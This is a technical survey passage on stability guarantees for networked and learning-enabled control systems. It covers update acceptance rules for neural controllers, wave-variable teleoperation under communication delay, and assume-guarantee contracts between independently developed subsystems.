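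*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both depend on a measured parameter, such as the mass of a rocket burning fuel. The method assumes known limits on the parameter and its rate of change. An engineer could in principle treat network weights as the parameter, but verification would then have to cover every combination of weights and states.

A learned module with fixed weights can instead adjust a few controller parameters. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026), either training or a runtime projection has to keep these parameters in an admissible set. The Lyapunov function then decreases exponentially. It depends only on the state, so it is again a shared function. Without the projection, the proof relies on the trained module keeping the parameters in the admissible set in every situation.

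Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, replace the fixed rate limit with one that depends on the robot's motion. Their controller makes a robot arm behave like a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$ with damping $d$. For a position error $e$ that changes at the rate $v$, passivity along one axis requires

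$$\tfrac12\frac{dm}{dt}v^2+\tfrac12\frac{dk}{dt}e^2-d\,v^2\le0 .$$

At every step, a small optimization problem finds the permitted rates closest to the requested ones. For example, with $m=2$ kg, $k=200$ N/m and critical damping, $d$ is 40 N s/m. At $e=0.1$ m and $v=0.2$ m/s, the damping dissipates 1.6 W, so the stiffness may rise by 320 N/m per second. Lowering the virtual mass by 5 kg per second allows a further 20 N/m per second. If something holds the arm in place away from its target, $v$ is zero and the stiffness can't rise at all, whereas an energy tank could still supply the energy for the increase.

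Dinc and colleagues tested the method on a seven-joint Kinova arm while people pushed it. They report that the method followed the requested stiffness less conservatively than an energy tank did. The method needs an accurate model of the arm and a measurement of the contact force. The requested stiffness could come from any source, including a policy that is still learning.

### Accepting an update only if it fits a budget

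*Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) uses the current state to decide on each update. The controllers are again RENs driven by the residual, which equals the disturbance if the model is exact. Each new REN starts with zero internal state and receives the plant's current state as its first input, so every update feeds the plant's state back into the controller.

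The earlier plant, $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t+w_t$, forms a stable loop with a REN that passes on its input, provided the REN is not updated. But if the engineer updates the weights at every step, even to the same values, the controller always applies $u_t=x_t$, and the state grows by 50 per cent per step.

The acceptance rule is

$$\gamma_F\,(\gamma_M+1)\,|x_t|\;\le\;r_i ,$$

where $\gamma_F$ is the plant's gain, $\gamma_M$ the gain of the new REN and $r_i$ the budget for the $i$-th update. The left-hand side bounds the effect of the current state until the next update. If the squares of the budgets have a finite sum, disturbances of finite energy produce states and actions of finite energy, for any number of updates and with no minimum time between them.

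In the example, $\gamma_F=2$ and $\gamma_M=1$, so a budget of 2 allows an update only if $|x_t|\le0.5$. From $x=1$, the first action takes the state to 1.5, and the state then halves at every step. The rule blocks an update at 1.5 and 0.75 and allows one at 0.375. At 0.75, it would still allow a weaker REN with a gain of up to 0.33.

Because the budgets have to shrink, persistent noise can eventually block all updates. Saccani and colleagues also prove ISS for updates at fixed times. There the budgets include a constant part proportional to the largest disturbance, so learning can continue.

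In the first simulation, two robots pass through a narrow valley, and the controller attempts an update every 0.1 seconds. Over 50 runs, its average cost was 35.1 per cent lower than that of a pre-trained controller, and 40.3 per cent lower when sudden shocks hit the robots. In the second, a robot follows a circle among moving obstacles, and the controller attempts an update at every step. Its cost was lower than that of both the pre-trained controller and a planner that recomputes its actions at every step. Neither comparison includes the same online learner without the acceptance rule, so the results don't show how much the rule reduces performance. The proof requires a stable plant and an exact model, and the paper defers adding a margin for model error to future work.

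### Several subsystems that learn at once

A local update keeps the whole network certified if the new weights satisfy the subsystem's published supply rate and something compensates for any jump in the storage function. Satisfying the supply rate isn't enough on its own. In the running example with $k_2=2$, the owner of the single lag can publish an output index of $1/3$ and then choose any $k_1$ up to 3, since $k_1k_2$ stays below 8. But the storage function is $x^2/(2k_1)$, so lowering $k_1$ from 3 to 1 triples the stored energy at the same $x$.

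If a controller's new weights violate its published supply rate, the composition condition has to be checked again. The new solution may need different coefficients $p_i$, which would change the total storage $\sum p_iV_i$, including the terms for subsystems that didn't update. Doubling one $p_i$ can double the total. Jang and Bridgeman avoid this for networks whose wiring changes but whose subsystems stay fixed. They require one fixed sum of storage functions to pass the composition test for every possible wiring.

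The rule allows more frequent updates when subsystems update together. Suppose every update multiplies the updating subsystem's storage by at most 4, and the total storage decays at 0.5 per second. If ten subsystems update at the same moment, the total grows by at most a factor of 4, so they can all update every 2.8 seconds. If they take turns, each update can again quadruple the total, because the energy may have moved to the subsystem that updates next. Each subsystem can then update only once every 28 seconds under the rule.

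Owners who can't coordinate their clocks can instead publish gains that include the effect of updating. If updates double the gain of each of two controllers from $\gamma_i$ to $2\gamma_i$, the small-gain condition becomes $\gamma_1\gamma_2<\tfrac14$. Alternatively, each owner can limit the sum of its own storage jumps to a fixed amount of energy. These limits add up regardless of timing, so ten subsystems limited to 0.5 J each, with weights $p_i=1$, can add at most 5 J to the network. An owner who reaches the limit must stop making updates that add energy, or offset them with energy that the subsystem has already dissipated.

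Zhao and Hill's *Dissipativity Theory for Switched Systems* (2005) covers loops in which both subsystems switch. Each mode has its own storage function, and "cross supply rates" track how the storage functions of the inactive modes change. Zhao and Hill merge the two subsystems' switching times into one list and conclude that a loop of two passive switched systems is also passive.

That conclusion doesn't guarantee stability, because the definition allows a cross supply rate to be any positive multiple of the active one. The definition therefore counts the one-state example as passive even if it switches back and forth between its two versions. If we remove the decay term and connect the controller to a mass, the controller can quadruple the loop's energy every half cycle by switching when $\xi$ is largest and switching back when $\xi$ is zero. For small gain, Zhao and Hill add a condition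 that limits the cross supply rates of both subsystems by the same multiple of the active ones, so the owners have to compare these rates as well as their gains.

### Which proofs cover the learning phase

Junnarkar and colleagues look for a new storage function after each training step, so their proof covers each set of weights only while those weights stay fixed. The plug-and-play controllers of Saccani and colleagues keep their gain bound at every training step, so a trial can safely use any intermediate weights, as long as they don't change during the trial. When a subsystem joins or leaves, the bound restarts with an extra term equal to the square root of the energy then stored in the RENs. The guarantee therefore survives a finite number of changes, but for an endless series the sum of these terms would have to stay bounded.

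*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) presents a method that learns which of several fixed controllers to use. Every candidate must satisfy the same stability bounds, and the effect of its starting state must decay exponentially, which limits how much each switch can degrade performance.

| Method | What changes during operation | Does the proof cover the changes? |
|---|---|---|
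| Saccani and colleagues, acceptance rule | all weights of the REN | yes, for a stable plant and an exact model |
| Dinc and colleagues | virtual mass, stiffness and damping | yes, passivity at every moment |
| *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* | controller parameters set by a fixed network | yes, while they stay in the admissible set |
| Saccani and colleagues, plug-and-play | members of the network and their local gains | yes for permitted network changes, no for learning within a run |
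| Junnarkar and colleagues | nothing after training | no, only fixed weights |

None of these proofs covers controllers from different owners that learn independently in the same loop.

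## Wave variables for links with communication delay

The guarantees so far assume that signals pass between subsystems instantly, but over a network they arrive later. A constant delay changes neither the size nor the shape of a signal, so it has a gain of 1, and a small-gain certificate still holds. The passivity theorem's guarantee, however, can fail under delay. For example, two first-order lags with gains of 1,000 each form a stable negative feedback loop, but a total delay of two millionths of a time unit is enough to make it unstable.

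### How a link becomes an energy source

Suppose an operator moves a handle with velocity $v_o$. A link sends this velocity to a remote robot, which moves with velocity $v_r$, meets a contact force $F_r$ and sends the force back. The handle then pushes against the operator's hand with a force $F_o$. The net power flowing into the link is

$$F_ov_o-F_rv_r .$$

Without delay, the two terms are equal, so the link neither stores nor creates energy. With a delay $T$ in each direction, $v_r(t)=v_o(t-T)$ and $F_o(t)=F_r(t-T)$, so the terms no longer cancel.

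For example, suppose the remote robot pushes a damper of 20 N s/m and the operator moves the handle back and forth once per second at up to 0.1 m/s. The damper absorbs 0.1 W on average. If the delay is 0.25 seconds each way, the force returns half a cycle late and pushes the hand in the direction it is already moving. The operator therefore also receives 0.1 W on average, so the link creates 0.2 W in total.

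*Telerobotic system*, Slotine and Niemeyer's patent on the solution below, describes what happens when the robot touches an object. The operator keeps pushing because no resistance has arrived yet, so the robot presses hard on the object. The large force then returns and throws the handle back, the robot copies this motion, and the resulting oscillation soon makes the system unusable.

### Sending waves instead of force and velocity

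The remedy is to send combinations of the two port signals:

$$u=\frac{bv+F}{\sqrt{2b}},\qquad w=\frac{bv-F}{\sqrt{2b}} .$$

In this section, $u$ and $w$ are these wave variables, not the port input and the supply rate. The wave $u$ travels from the operator to the robot and $w$ travels back. The number $b>0$ is the wave impedance, in the same units as a damper. Subtracting the squares gives

$$\frac{u^2-w^2}{2}=\frac{(bv+F)^2-(bv-F)^2}{4b}=F\,v ,$$

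so the power at each end is the difference between the power of the two waves.

Let the delays be $T_1$ towards the robot and $T_2$ back, so that $u_r(t)=u_o(t-T_1)$ and $w_o(t)=w_r(t-T_2)$. If the link is empty at the start, the energy that has flowed into it is

$$\int_0^t(F_ov_o-F_rv_r)\,ds=\frac12\int_0^t\big(u_o^2-u_r^2+w_r^2-w_o^2\big)\,ds=\frac12\int_{t-T_1}^t u_o^2\,ds+\frac12\int_{t-T_2}^t w_r^2\,ds .$$

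This is the energy of the waves still in transit, which is never negative. The link is therefore passive for any constant delays, even unknown ones.

The operator's computer measures $v_o$, receives $w_o$, applies the force $F_o=bv_o-\sqrt{2b}\,w_o$ and sends $u_o=\sqrt{2b}\,v_o-w_o$. The robot's computer solves the same two equations, with subscript $r$ in place of $o$, for $v_r$ and $w_r$.

Anderson and Spong published the scattering transformation in 1989, in *Bilateral control of teleoperators with time delay*, and tried it on a single-axis handle with force feedback. *Passivity-based PI control of first-order systems with I/O communication delays* (2015) explains their reasoning. An ideal electrical transmission line delays signals without creating energy, and a change of variables turns its equations into two pure delays. Anderson and Spong applied this change in reverse, so that two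 delays behave like a transmission line. Niemeyer and Slotine introduced the equivalent wave variables in *Stable adaptive teleoperation* (1991).

### What the operator feels

Passivity holds for every $b$, but the choice affects how the remote object feels. If the robot and the object together resist motion like an impedance $Z$ (the ratio of force to velocity), the returning wave is $R$ times the arriving one, where

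$$R=\frac{b-Z}{b+Z} .$$

Only a damper with coefficient exactly $b$ reflects nothing. The reflection coefficient is $R=1$ in free space and $R=-1$ at a rigid wall. In *Communication-Induced Disturbances in Haptic Telepresence Systems*, Kuschel, Hirche and Buss (2005) approximate the delay and find that free space then feels like a mass of $bT$ in series with a damper. It follows from the same equations that a rigid wall feels like a spring of stiffness $b/T$ for slow movements.

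| Wave impedance $b$ | Delay each way | Free space feels like | A rigid wall feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 N s/m | 0.25 s | a mass of 5 kg | a spring of 80 N/m |
| 200 N s/m | 0.25 s | a mass of 50 kg | a spring of 800 N/m |
| 20 N s/m | 0.025 s | a mass of 0.5 kg | a spring of 800 N/m |

A higher wave impedance $b$ makes walls feel firmer but free motion heavier, so Slotine and Niemeyer treat $b$ as a tuning parameter that trades speed for force feedback. Improving both requires a shorter delay.

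Reflected waves also return as echoes. With $b=20$ and a remote damper of 60 N s/m, $R=-0.5$. If the operator holds the handle still, the handle end reflects the whole wave, so a disturbance comes back every 0.5 seconds at half its previous size. With a damper of 380 N s/m, the disturbance keeps 90 per cent of its size on each return, and two thirds remains after two seconds. Engineers can reduce the echoes by making the robot's controller behave like a damper of $b$ in free motion. The operator then feels that damper and needs 10 N to move the handle at 0.5 m/s.

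### When the delay changes

On the internet the delay varies. Lozano, Chopra and Spong, in *Passivation of Force Reflecting Bilateral Teleoperators with Time Varying Delay*, show that a wave link can create energy while the delay grows but not while it shrinks. A growing delay stretches the wave. If the delay rises by 0.3 seconds per second, a segment of the wave sent over one second is received over $1/0.7\approx1.43$ seconds at the same amplitude, so it carries 43 per cent more energy.

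Their repair is to multiply each arriving wave by a gain $f$ that satisfies

$$f^2\le1-\frac{dT}{dt} .$$

In the example, $f$ can be at most 0.84. The delay must grow by less than one second per second, and the receiver needs a bound on this growth rate but not the delay itself. In a simulation with a steadily growing delay, the robot's motion in free space and the contact forces at a wall diverged without the gains but stayed bounded with them.

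This restores passivity, but the robot's position can still drift from the handle's. The link transmits velocity, so every error in the received velocity adds a permanent position offset. If the robot's end reflects nothing and the operator moves the handle by 10 cm while the delay grows at the rate above, the robot moves $0.84\times1.43\times10\approx12$ cm. Lost data and rounding have similar effects.

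In *Bilateral Teleoperation over the Internet*, Chopra, Spong and colleagues observed this drift with two motorized paddles and a delay that rose and fell by 0.3 seconds per second. They then also sent the handle's position and added a limited force that pulls the robot towards it. The tracking error went to zero in their experiments. Their proof shows only that the velocities and the error of the robot's velocity controller stay bounded from suitable starting states, and they leave open whether the tracking error can be bounded. Other designs synchronize positions directly instead of using wave variables. According to *Towards Manipulability of Interactive Lagrangian Systems* (2018), most of these designs depend on the size of the delay when it varies.

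### Lost packets and sampling

A packet network sends the wave as separate numbers, and a delay that jumps from packet to packet has no useful $dT/dt$. We can still track the energy by counting it per packet. A value $u$ held for a sampling time $\Delta t$ carries energy $\tfrac12u^2\Delta t$. If the receiver uses each packet at most once and fills the gaps with zeros, it never outputs more energy than the sender supplied, even when packets are late, lost or out of order.

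Holding the last value in a gap is less safe than filling it with zero. If the sender transmits 3, 0, 0 and the network loses the two zeros, the receiver puts out 3, 3, 3, which has three times the energy. But filling every gap with zero weakens the signal, so a steady wave that loses half its packets also loses half its energy. *Stability and Transparency Analysis of a Bilateral Teleoperation* (Bakhshi and Talebi, 2017) describes methods that reconstruct or estimate the missing values. An estimate can also contain too much energy. To prevent this, the sender can include in each packet the total energy sent so far, and the receiver can fill gaps with any values that keep its own total below the latest figure. This method applies the energy accounting of a passivity observer to a wave.

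Sampling can create energy in the same way if a slow sender transmits the peaks of a fast wave. Sending the average over each interval avoids this, because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Wave variables don't correct sampling errors between each computer and its robot, so those still have to be handled locally.

### Subsystems that are not passive

For a subsystem with incoming wave $u$ and outgoing wave $w$, passivity means that $\int w^2\,dt$ never exceeds $\int u^2\,dt$ by more than a fixed amount, so the wave gain is at most 1. The transform therefore turns the passivity theorem into a small-gain theorem, which still holds under delay. Matiakis, Hirche and Buss use this in *Independent-of-Delay Stability of Nonlinear Networked Control Systems by Scattering Transformation* to compensate for a shortage of passivity at one end with an excess at the other.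 A subsystem with a shortage has a wave gain above 1, so the other subsystem needs a wave gain correspondingly below 1.

Their example is a 1 kg mass on a stiffening spring with negative damping, which pushes the mass along with 4 N for every m/s of its velocity. The mass is unstable on its own. Its stored energy satisfies $dV/dt=Fv+4v^2$, and for $b>8$ this implies a wave gain of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+8}{b-8}} .$$

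The controller at the other end of the link applies a force of $-kv$, and its wave gain is $|b-k|/(b+k)$. The product is below 1 exactly when

$$k>4\qquad\text{and}\qquad b>\frac{2k}{\sqrt{k-4}} .$$

For $k=20$ the limit is $b=10$, where the two gains are 3 and $\tfrac13$. For $k=8$ the limit is 8, the lowest possible. (Matiakis and colleagues state the condition in terms of $1/b$.) In their simulations with a round-trip delay of half a second, the loop became unstable at $b \approx 7.1$ for $k=20$ and $b \approx 4.2$ for $k=8$, so the condition is somewhat conservative. Without the transform, the loop was unstable at round-trip delays of about 70 and 150 milliseconds.

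It may seem surprising that a controller a quarter of a second away can stabilize an unstable mass. In fact the transform does much of the work on the spot. Solving the wave equation at the mass for the force gives

$$F=\sqrt{2b}\,u-bv ,$$

so the local computer adds a damper of strength $b$ that doesn't depend on the link.

The proof uses only the delay's gain of 1, and Matiakis and colleagues note that it also holds for any other link with that gain. Examples are a varying delay with the gain $f$ and a packet link whose receiver uses each packet once. *A distributed controller approach for delay-independent stability of networked control systems* (Hirche, Matiakis and Buss, 2009) generalizes the transform and gives a necessary and sufficient condition for linear subsystems with one input and one output. *Delay-independent stability of (Q, S, R)-dissipative networked systems with a distributed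 controller* (Matiakis and Hirche, 2009) extends it to general quadratic supply rates.

### The dynamic scattering controller

After the transform, two subsystems can still fail to fit each other. Polushin (2026), in *Interconnections of Dissipative Networks Through a Dynamic Scattering Controller*, adds a designed block between them. He makes three assumptions about each subsystem:

- It is dissipative with a known quadratic supply rate, given by a symmetric matrix.
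- The matrix has as many negative eigenvalues as the subsystem has outputs. For one input and one output, this means exactly one. With none the inequality would never limit the output, and with two it would demand the impossible, because every non-zero input would draw out energy.
- A computer can calculate the transform from the signals it actually has, which are the incoming wave and the subsystem's output.

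The eigenvectors of the matrix supply the wave variables. In the case of one input and one output, they turn the supply rate into

$$\lambda_+p^2-\lambda_-q^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the incoming and $q$ the outgoing wave. The subsystem's gain from $p$ to $q$ is then at most $\sqrt{\lambda_+/\lambda_-}$. Polushin connects both subsystems to a stable linear block that receives their outgoing waves and returns the incoming ones, and gives a recipe that makes the block's gain small enough. The weighted sum of all the storage functions then falls at a rate of at least $\delta(|p|^2+|q|^2)$, apart from what external signals add. His design procedure needs the supply rates but no internal models, and the two subsystems may have different numbers of inputs and outputs.

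The interconnection then has a finite $L_2$ gain from the external signals to every internal signal. It also has a quadratic supply rate that satisfies the same three assumptions. This supply rate penalizes every output by the same positive $\delta$, which gives it the right number of negative eigenvalues. An engineer can therefore treat the interconnection as one subsystem and connect it to the next by the same procedure. Polushin's earlier method used approximations that typically made the second assumption fail after some number of steps, which limited the size of the network.

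In the simulated example, the controller connects a two-joint arm with two inputs to a nonlinear system with one input, and the guaranteed gain is 6. The paper shows only one such connection and doesn't report how the gain grows when an engineer repeats the procedure. A separate 2025 conference paper covers delay, but the inequality in this paper extends to constant delays between the block and the transforms if we add the energy of the waves in transit to the storage function.

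The method also assumes that the designer can choose the connection. Two controllers that exchange data can do so through Polushin's block, but two machines on one shaft already affect each other directly.

### Fitting a third party's controller from outside

The two ends must use the same port signals, wave scaling and rule for missing packets. They should also use the same $b$, though a mismatch doesn't create energy, because the power identity holds at each end with that end's own $b$. If $b$ is 20 at the operator's end and 80 at the robot's, the link acts like a gear, and at low frequencies the robot moves at half the handle's speed and the operator feels half the contact force. A scaling error is more dangerous. If the sender divides by $\sqrt b$ and the receiver decodes with $\sqrt{2b}$, every wave arrives with twice the energy it should have.

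Neither end needs the other's model, and a separate device can perform the transform at the port of a finished product. The main requirement, as Matiakis, Hirche and Buss state in *Local and remote control measures for Networked Control Systems*, is that a static controller can connect directly to the plant. The device must read the product's output and set its input without adding delay. It can't remove a delay inside the product, such as the computing time of a converter's control, because that delay is part of the product's behaviour at the port.

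The transform also requires a known supply rate. It converts a known property into one that survives delay, but it doesn't show that an opaque controller has that property. An energy tank between the controller and the transform can enforce passivity locally, and the transform then preserves it across the delayed link.

*Distributed Optimal Secondary Frequency Control in Power Networks with Delay Independent Stability* (2022) applies scattering transforms to the messages between controllers at different nodes, while the power lines still couple the nodes physically. The proof treats the transformed links as one passive component and the rest of the system as another.

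Recent learning-based work aims to improve remote operation, not to connect a separately certified neural controller over a delayed link. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Gain Tuning in Control of Teleoperation Manipulators* (2026) tunes the gains of a remotely operated arm under varying delay. *Beyond Wave Variables* (2025) proposes a data-driven ensemble and criticizes the traditional wave-variable design for assuming constant delays and often linear dynamics. The parts for connecting a certified controller already exist. The port-Hamiltonian controller of Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate is passive for every choice of weights, so wave variables could connect it to any passive counterpart over any constant delay, as long as its weights stay fixed.

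## Contracts between independently developed subsystems

Wave variables and the composition conditions all assume a known property of each subsystem. When different companies develop the subsystems, each company has to write an assume-guarantee contract, which states its subsystem's property and the conditions under which that property holds. For example, a trained controller may keep its output within 0.8 only while its measurements stay within 1.

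### Assumption, guarantee and refinement

A contract pairs an assumption about a subsystem's input, such as $|u|\le1$, with a guarantee about its output, such as $|y|\le0.8$. A subsystem satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Two contracts are compatible if each one's guarantee implies the other's assumption.

*Contracts as specifications for dynamical systems in driving variable form* (Besselink, Johansson and van der Schaft, 2018) writes a contract's assumption and guarantee as linear dynamical systems, so the contract can describe how signals evolve over time. The supplier of a subsystem has to check only its interconnection with the assumption, because the assumption can produce every motion that any permitted counterpart can.

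In their example, a car follows another at a distance of $h$ times its own speed. The contract assumes only that the lead car's position changes at the rate of its speed. With positions $s_i$, speeds $v_i$ and the spacing error $e=s_1-s_2-hv_2$, the follower accelerates at

$$\frac{v_1-v_2+k\,e}{h},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\frac{de}{dt}=-k\,e .$$

If the gap between the cars starts out correct, it stays correct whatever controls the lead car, even an opaque neural controller. An incorrect gap also returns to the correct value, but the contract covers only cases where the gap starts out correct.

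The assumption is weak enough to allow the lead car to stop almost instantly from 30 m/s. If $h$ is one second, the follower then has to brake at 30 m/s². This is about three times what an ordinary car can do, so a usable contract would also limit the lead car's braking.

One contract refines another if it accepts at least the same counterparts and guarantees at least as much with them. Besselink and colleagues prove that any subsystem that satisfies the refining contract also satisfies the original, so it can replace a subsystem built to the original. For example, a controller that guarantees $|y|\le0.7$ for $|u|\le2$ can replace the controller above. A controller that guarantees $|y|\le0.2$ can't if it needs $|u|\le0.5$, even though its guarantee is tighter. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (Shali, van der Schaft and Besselink, 2021) develops a version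 for subsystems with separate inputs and outputs, and shows how to combine contracts in two special cases.

### Gain bounds, ISS estimates and supply rates as contracts

An engineer can write each local property from earlier sections as a family of contracts, one for every number $b\ge0$ and time $T$.

| Property | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ gain at most $\gamma$ | input energy up to $T$ is at most $b$ | output energy up to $T$ is at most $\gamma^2b$ plus the energy stored at the start |
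| ISS | $\lvert u\rvert\le b$ up to $T$ | $\lvert x(T)\rvert\le\beta(\lvert x(0)\rvert,T)+\gamma(b)$ |
| dissipativity with supply rate $w$ | net supply up to $T$ is at most $b$ | $V(x(T))\le V(x(0))+b$ |

*A Small Gain Theorem for Parametric Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Kim, Arcak and Seshia, 2017) calls such a family a parametric contract and recovers the classical small-gain theorem from it. A family can be much more informative than a single contract. Suppose a product has a gain of 0.7 and its supplier publishes only that $|y|\le1.4$ for $|u|\le2$. This contract does not refine the first contract, because it allows an output of 1.4 when $|u|\le1$. The family $|y|\le0.7\,b$ for $|u|\le b$ does refine it, because setting $b=1$ gives $|y|\le0.7$ for $|u|\le1$.

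The supply rate in the last row depends on both port signals, so it does not fit a contract format that restricts the input and output separately. However, the dissipation inequality holds for every input, so one can add the inequalities of two passive subsystems without first assuming that either is well behaved. This avoids the circular reasoning that becomes a problem when each subsystem's guarantee depends on the other's.

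### Circular promises

Consider two subsystems that both start at zero,

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=\sqrt{u_1},\quad y_1=x_1,\qquad\frac{dx_2}{dt}=\sqrt{u_2},\quad y_2=x_2,$$

connected so that $u_1=y_2$ and $u_2=y_1$. Each satisfies the contract "if the input stays at zero, the output stays at zero", and each guarantee is exactly the other's assumption. Yet $x_1=x_2=t^2/4$ solves both equations, so the outputs can leave zero together and reach 25 at $t=10$. Neither subsystem breaks its contract, because its input leaves zero at the same moment as its output.

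Saoud, Girard and Fribourg (2021), in *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems*, give a version of this example with one subsystem connected to itself. Their remedy is strong satisfaction: if the assumption has held up to time $t$, the guarantee must hold slightly beyond $t$. Each loop needs at least one subsystem that satisfies its contract in this stronger sense. The proof then moves forward in time:

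1. The outputs start within their guaranteed bounds.
2. If they have stayed within the bounds at every moment before $T$, they are also within them at $T$. This requires bounds that include their end points and outputs that are continuous, at least from the left.
3. All the assumptions therefore hold up to $T$, so the strong subsystem keeps its guarantee a little longer. This keeps the next subsystem's assumption true, and so on round the loop.

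The guarantees then have no moment at which they can first fail. Chains without loops don't need strong satisfaction. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) reaches similar conclusions for systems whose states can also jump.

A delay at one output gives strong satisfaction because the output can't react immediately. Holding each output sample constant until the next sample has the same effect. A margin between the guarantee and the assumption also works. If one subsystem guarantees $|y|\le0.8$ and the other needs only $|y|\le0.9$, a continuous output takes some time to get from the first bound to the second.

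For contracts with fixed bounds, Saoud and colleagues prove that ordinary satisfaction is enough if the equations are Lipschitz, meaning that the rates change at most in proportion to a change in state or input. The square root is not Lipschitz at zero, where its slope is infinite. ReLU and tanh networks are Lipschitz, but the theorem also requires the output to depend only on the internal state. A static controller's output depends directly on its current input, so the engineer has to include the controller's sampling delay or treat the controller and plant as one subsystem.

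The reasoning can be sound even when the loop isn't robust. With a delay, the square-root pair has only the zero solution, but the contract assumes no disturbance, and even a tiny one would start the growth.

### Starting inside the bounds

The first step of the proof matters as much as the others. Take

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1+x_2^2,\qquad\frac{dx_2}{dt}=-x_2+x_1^2 .$$

If both states start between 0 and 0.9, they stay there, because at $x_1=0.9$ the rate of change of $x_1$ is at most $-0.9+0.81=-0.09$. If both start at 2, they grow to infinity in less than 0.7 time units.

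The owners could instead promise that if the input stays within 0.9 from now on, the output will eventually stay within 0.9 too. Both subsystems satisfy this from any starting state, and each one's promised output bound matches the input bound the other assumes. But when the loop starts at 2, neither assumption ever holds, so the promises prove nothing about its behavior.

### From bounded to convergent

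Fixed bounds prove only that signals stay within those bounds. For example, if the bounds for the last pair are 1 instead of 0.9, its contracts still hold, but two states that start at exactly 1 stay there forever.

Convergence requires a family of shrinking bounds. Suppose that for every $b$, once the input stays within $b$, the first subsystem's output eventually stays within $0.8\,b$ and the second's within $0.9\,b$. If a fixed contract has already shown that the signals stay within some $b$, each trip round the loop multiplies the bound by $0.72$, so it falls to $0.037\,b$ after ten trips and tends to zero. If each supplier also promises that its output will reach the new bound within 3 seconds, ten trips take at most a minute. Without a time limit, the buyer knows that the signals converge but not how fast.

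Al Khatib and Zamani (2020) prove a general version in *Controller synthesis for interconnected systems using parametric assume-guarantee contracts*. They start from parameters for which every assumption holds, compute the guarantees, use these as the next assumptions, and repeat. If the sequence converges, the network satisfies the guarantees at the limit. Saoud and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem by Kim and colleagues avoids circular reasoning by requiring at least one subsystem to satisfy some contract whatever the others do.

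The parameters don't have to be distances from an equilibrium. Kim and colleagues use them to certify that congestion on two connected freeway segments is intermittent. Al Khatib and Zamani also design controllers this way. Their algorithm divides the range of possible assumptions into regions and looks for a controller for each. If it finds none at the finest division, it returns "unknown", but that result doesn't prove that no controller exists.

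### Certifying the wiring

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, build on a method that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985 for checking software in parts. In their April 2026 paper, the wiring gets a certificate of its own, which requires two implications:

- The parts' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world together imply every part's assumption.
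- The parts' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole.

The engineer checks the wiring against the stated contracts once. The wiring then works with any subsystems that satisfy those contracts, and the connected subsystems form a larger subsystem with its own contract.

For ISS-Lyapunov functions, they replace the true-or-false statements with sizes. Each part has a function $V_i$ that decays by itself while its input pushes it up. When the parts are connected, some of the decay has to cover the push from the other parts. Capucci and Myers call this amount the slack, and ISS survives if enough decay is left over. Suppose that in a loop

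$$\frac{dV_1}{dt}\le-V_1+0.6\,V_2,\qquad\frac{dV_2}{dt}\le-V_2+0.6\,V_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $d(V_1+V_2)/dt\le-0.4\,(V_1+V_2)$. The connection offsets 60 per cent of the decay, and the remaining 40 per cent is enough to prove stability.

Capucci and Myers's rule adds the functions with equal weights, so the subsystems' owners may have to rescale them first, as in the small-gain theorems for networks. Capucci and Myers work out only one ISS connection, in which one subsystem feeds another in series, and they leave practical software to future work.

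### Contracts for neural controllers

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes contracts at the boundaries between neural perception, symbolic reasoning, planning and control. Engineers would verify each component locally, then check that its guarantees satisfy its neighbours' assumptions. The agenda also calls for properties that relate a network's output to the symbols the next component uses, because properties of the network alone do not cover that translation.

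Some neural certificates from earlier sections already work as contracts, although the papers don't present them that way. The condition that Zhou and colleagues verified in 2025 implies that, without disturbances, if all the Lyapunov functions in a neighbourhood are at most $b$, the subsystem's own Lyapunov function is at most $(1-\eta)\,b$ at the next step. This is a parametric contract with a contraction factor of $1-\eta$. It avoids the circularity problem because each step depends only on the previous one. But an outsider can't check the assumption at the port, because the neighbours' Lyapunov functions depend on internal states. The 2026 plug-and-play controllers of Saccani and colleagues are closer to a supplier contract, because each new member has to satisfy a gain limit that depends only on its own links.

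### What the supplier discloses and who checks it

A supplier can publish the assumption, guarantee, permitted starting states, settling time and software version while keeping the model and network weights private. The buyer can then check without a model of the product that the contracts match.

Proving that a product satisfies its contract usually requires access to its internals. For discrete-time systems and contracts made of linear constraints, Sharf, Besselink and colleagues (2020), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems*, reduce this proof to linear programming. They check refinement the same way, and prove a safety property for two automated vehicles as an example. An auditor bound by confidentiality could repeat such a proof. For a neural controller, the auditor would also need either a verifier that can handle the network or a network designed to satisfy the required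 bound.

The buyer can also calculate what to ask for. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia) gives a formula for the quotient of two contracts. Given the contracts for the whole system and for one part, the quotient is the weakest contract that the missing part must satisfy. In the example with shrinking bounds, if the buyer needs a factor of 0.72 per round and the plant has a factor of 0.9, the buyer can ask suppliers for 0.8. The buyer doesn't have to disclose the plant model either.

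If no supplier can meet the request, the two sides have to adjust their contracts. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, parameterize contracts for linear subsystems so that the compatible parameters form a convex set, and define a function that measures how far a proposal is from compatibility. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) lets the subsystems negotiate their contracts. Negotiation can reveal more than a single published contract does, because each answer to "what can you guarantee if I stay within $b$?" gives the buyer another point on the product's gain curve.

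### Software updates

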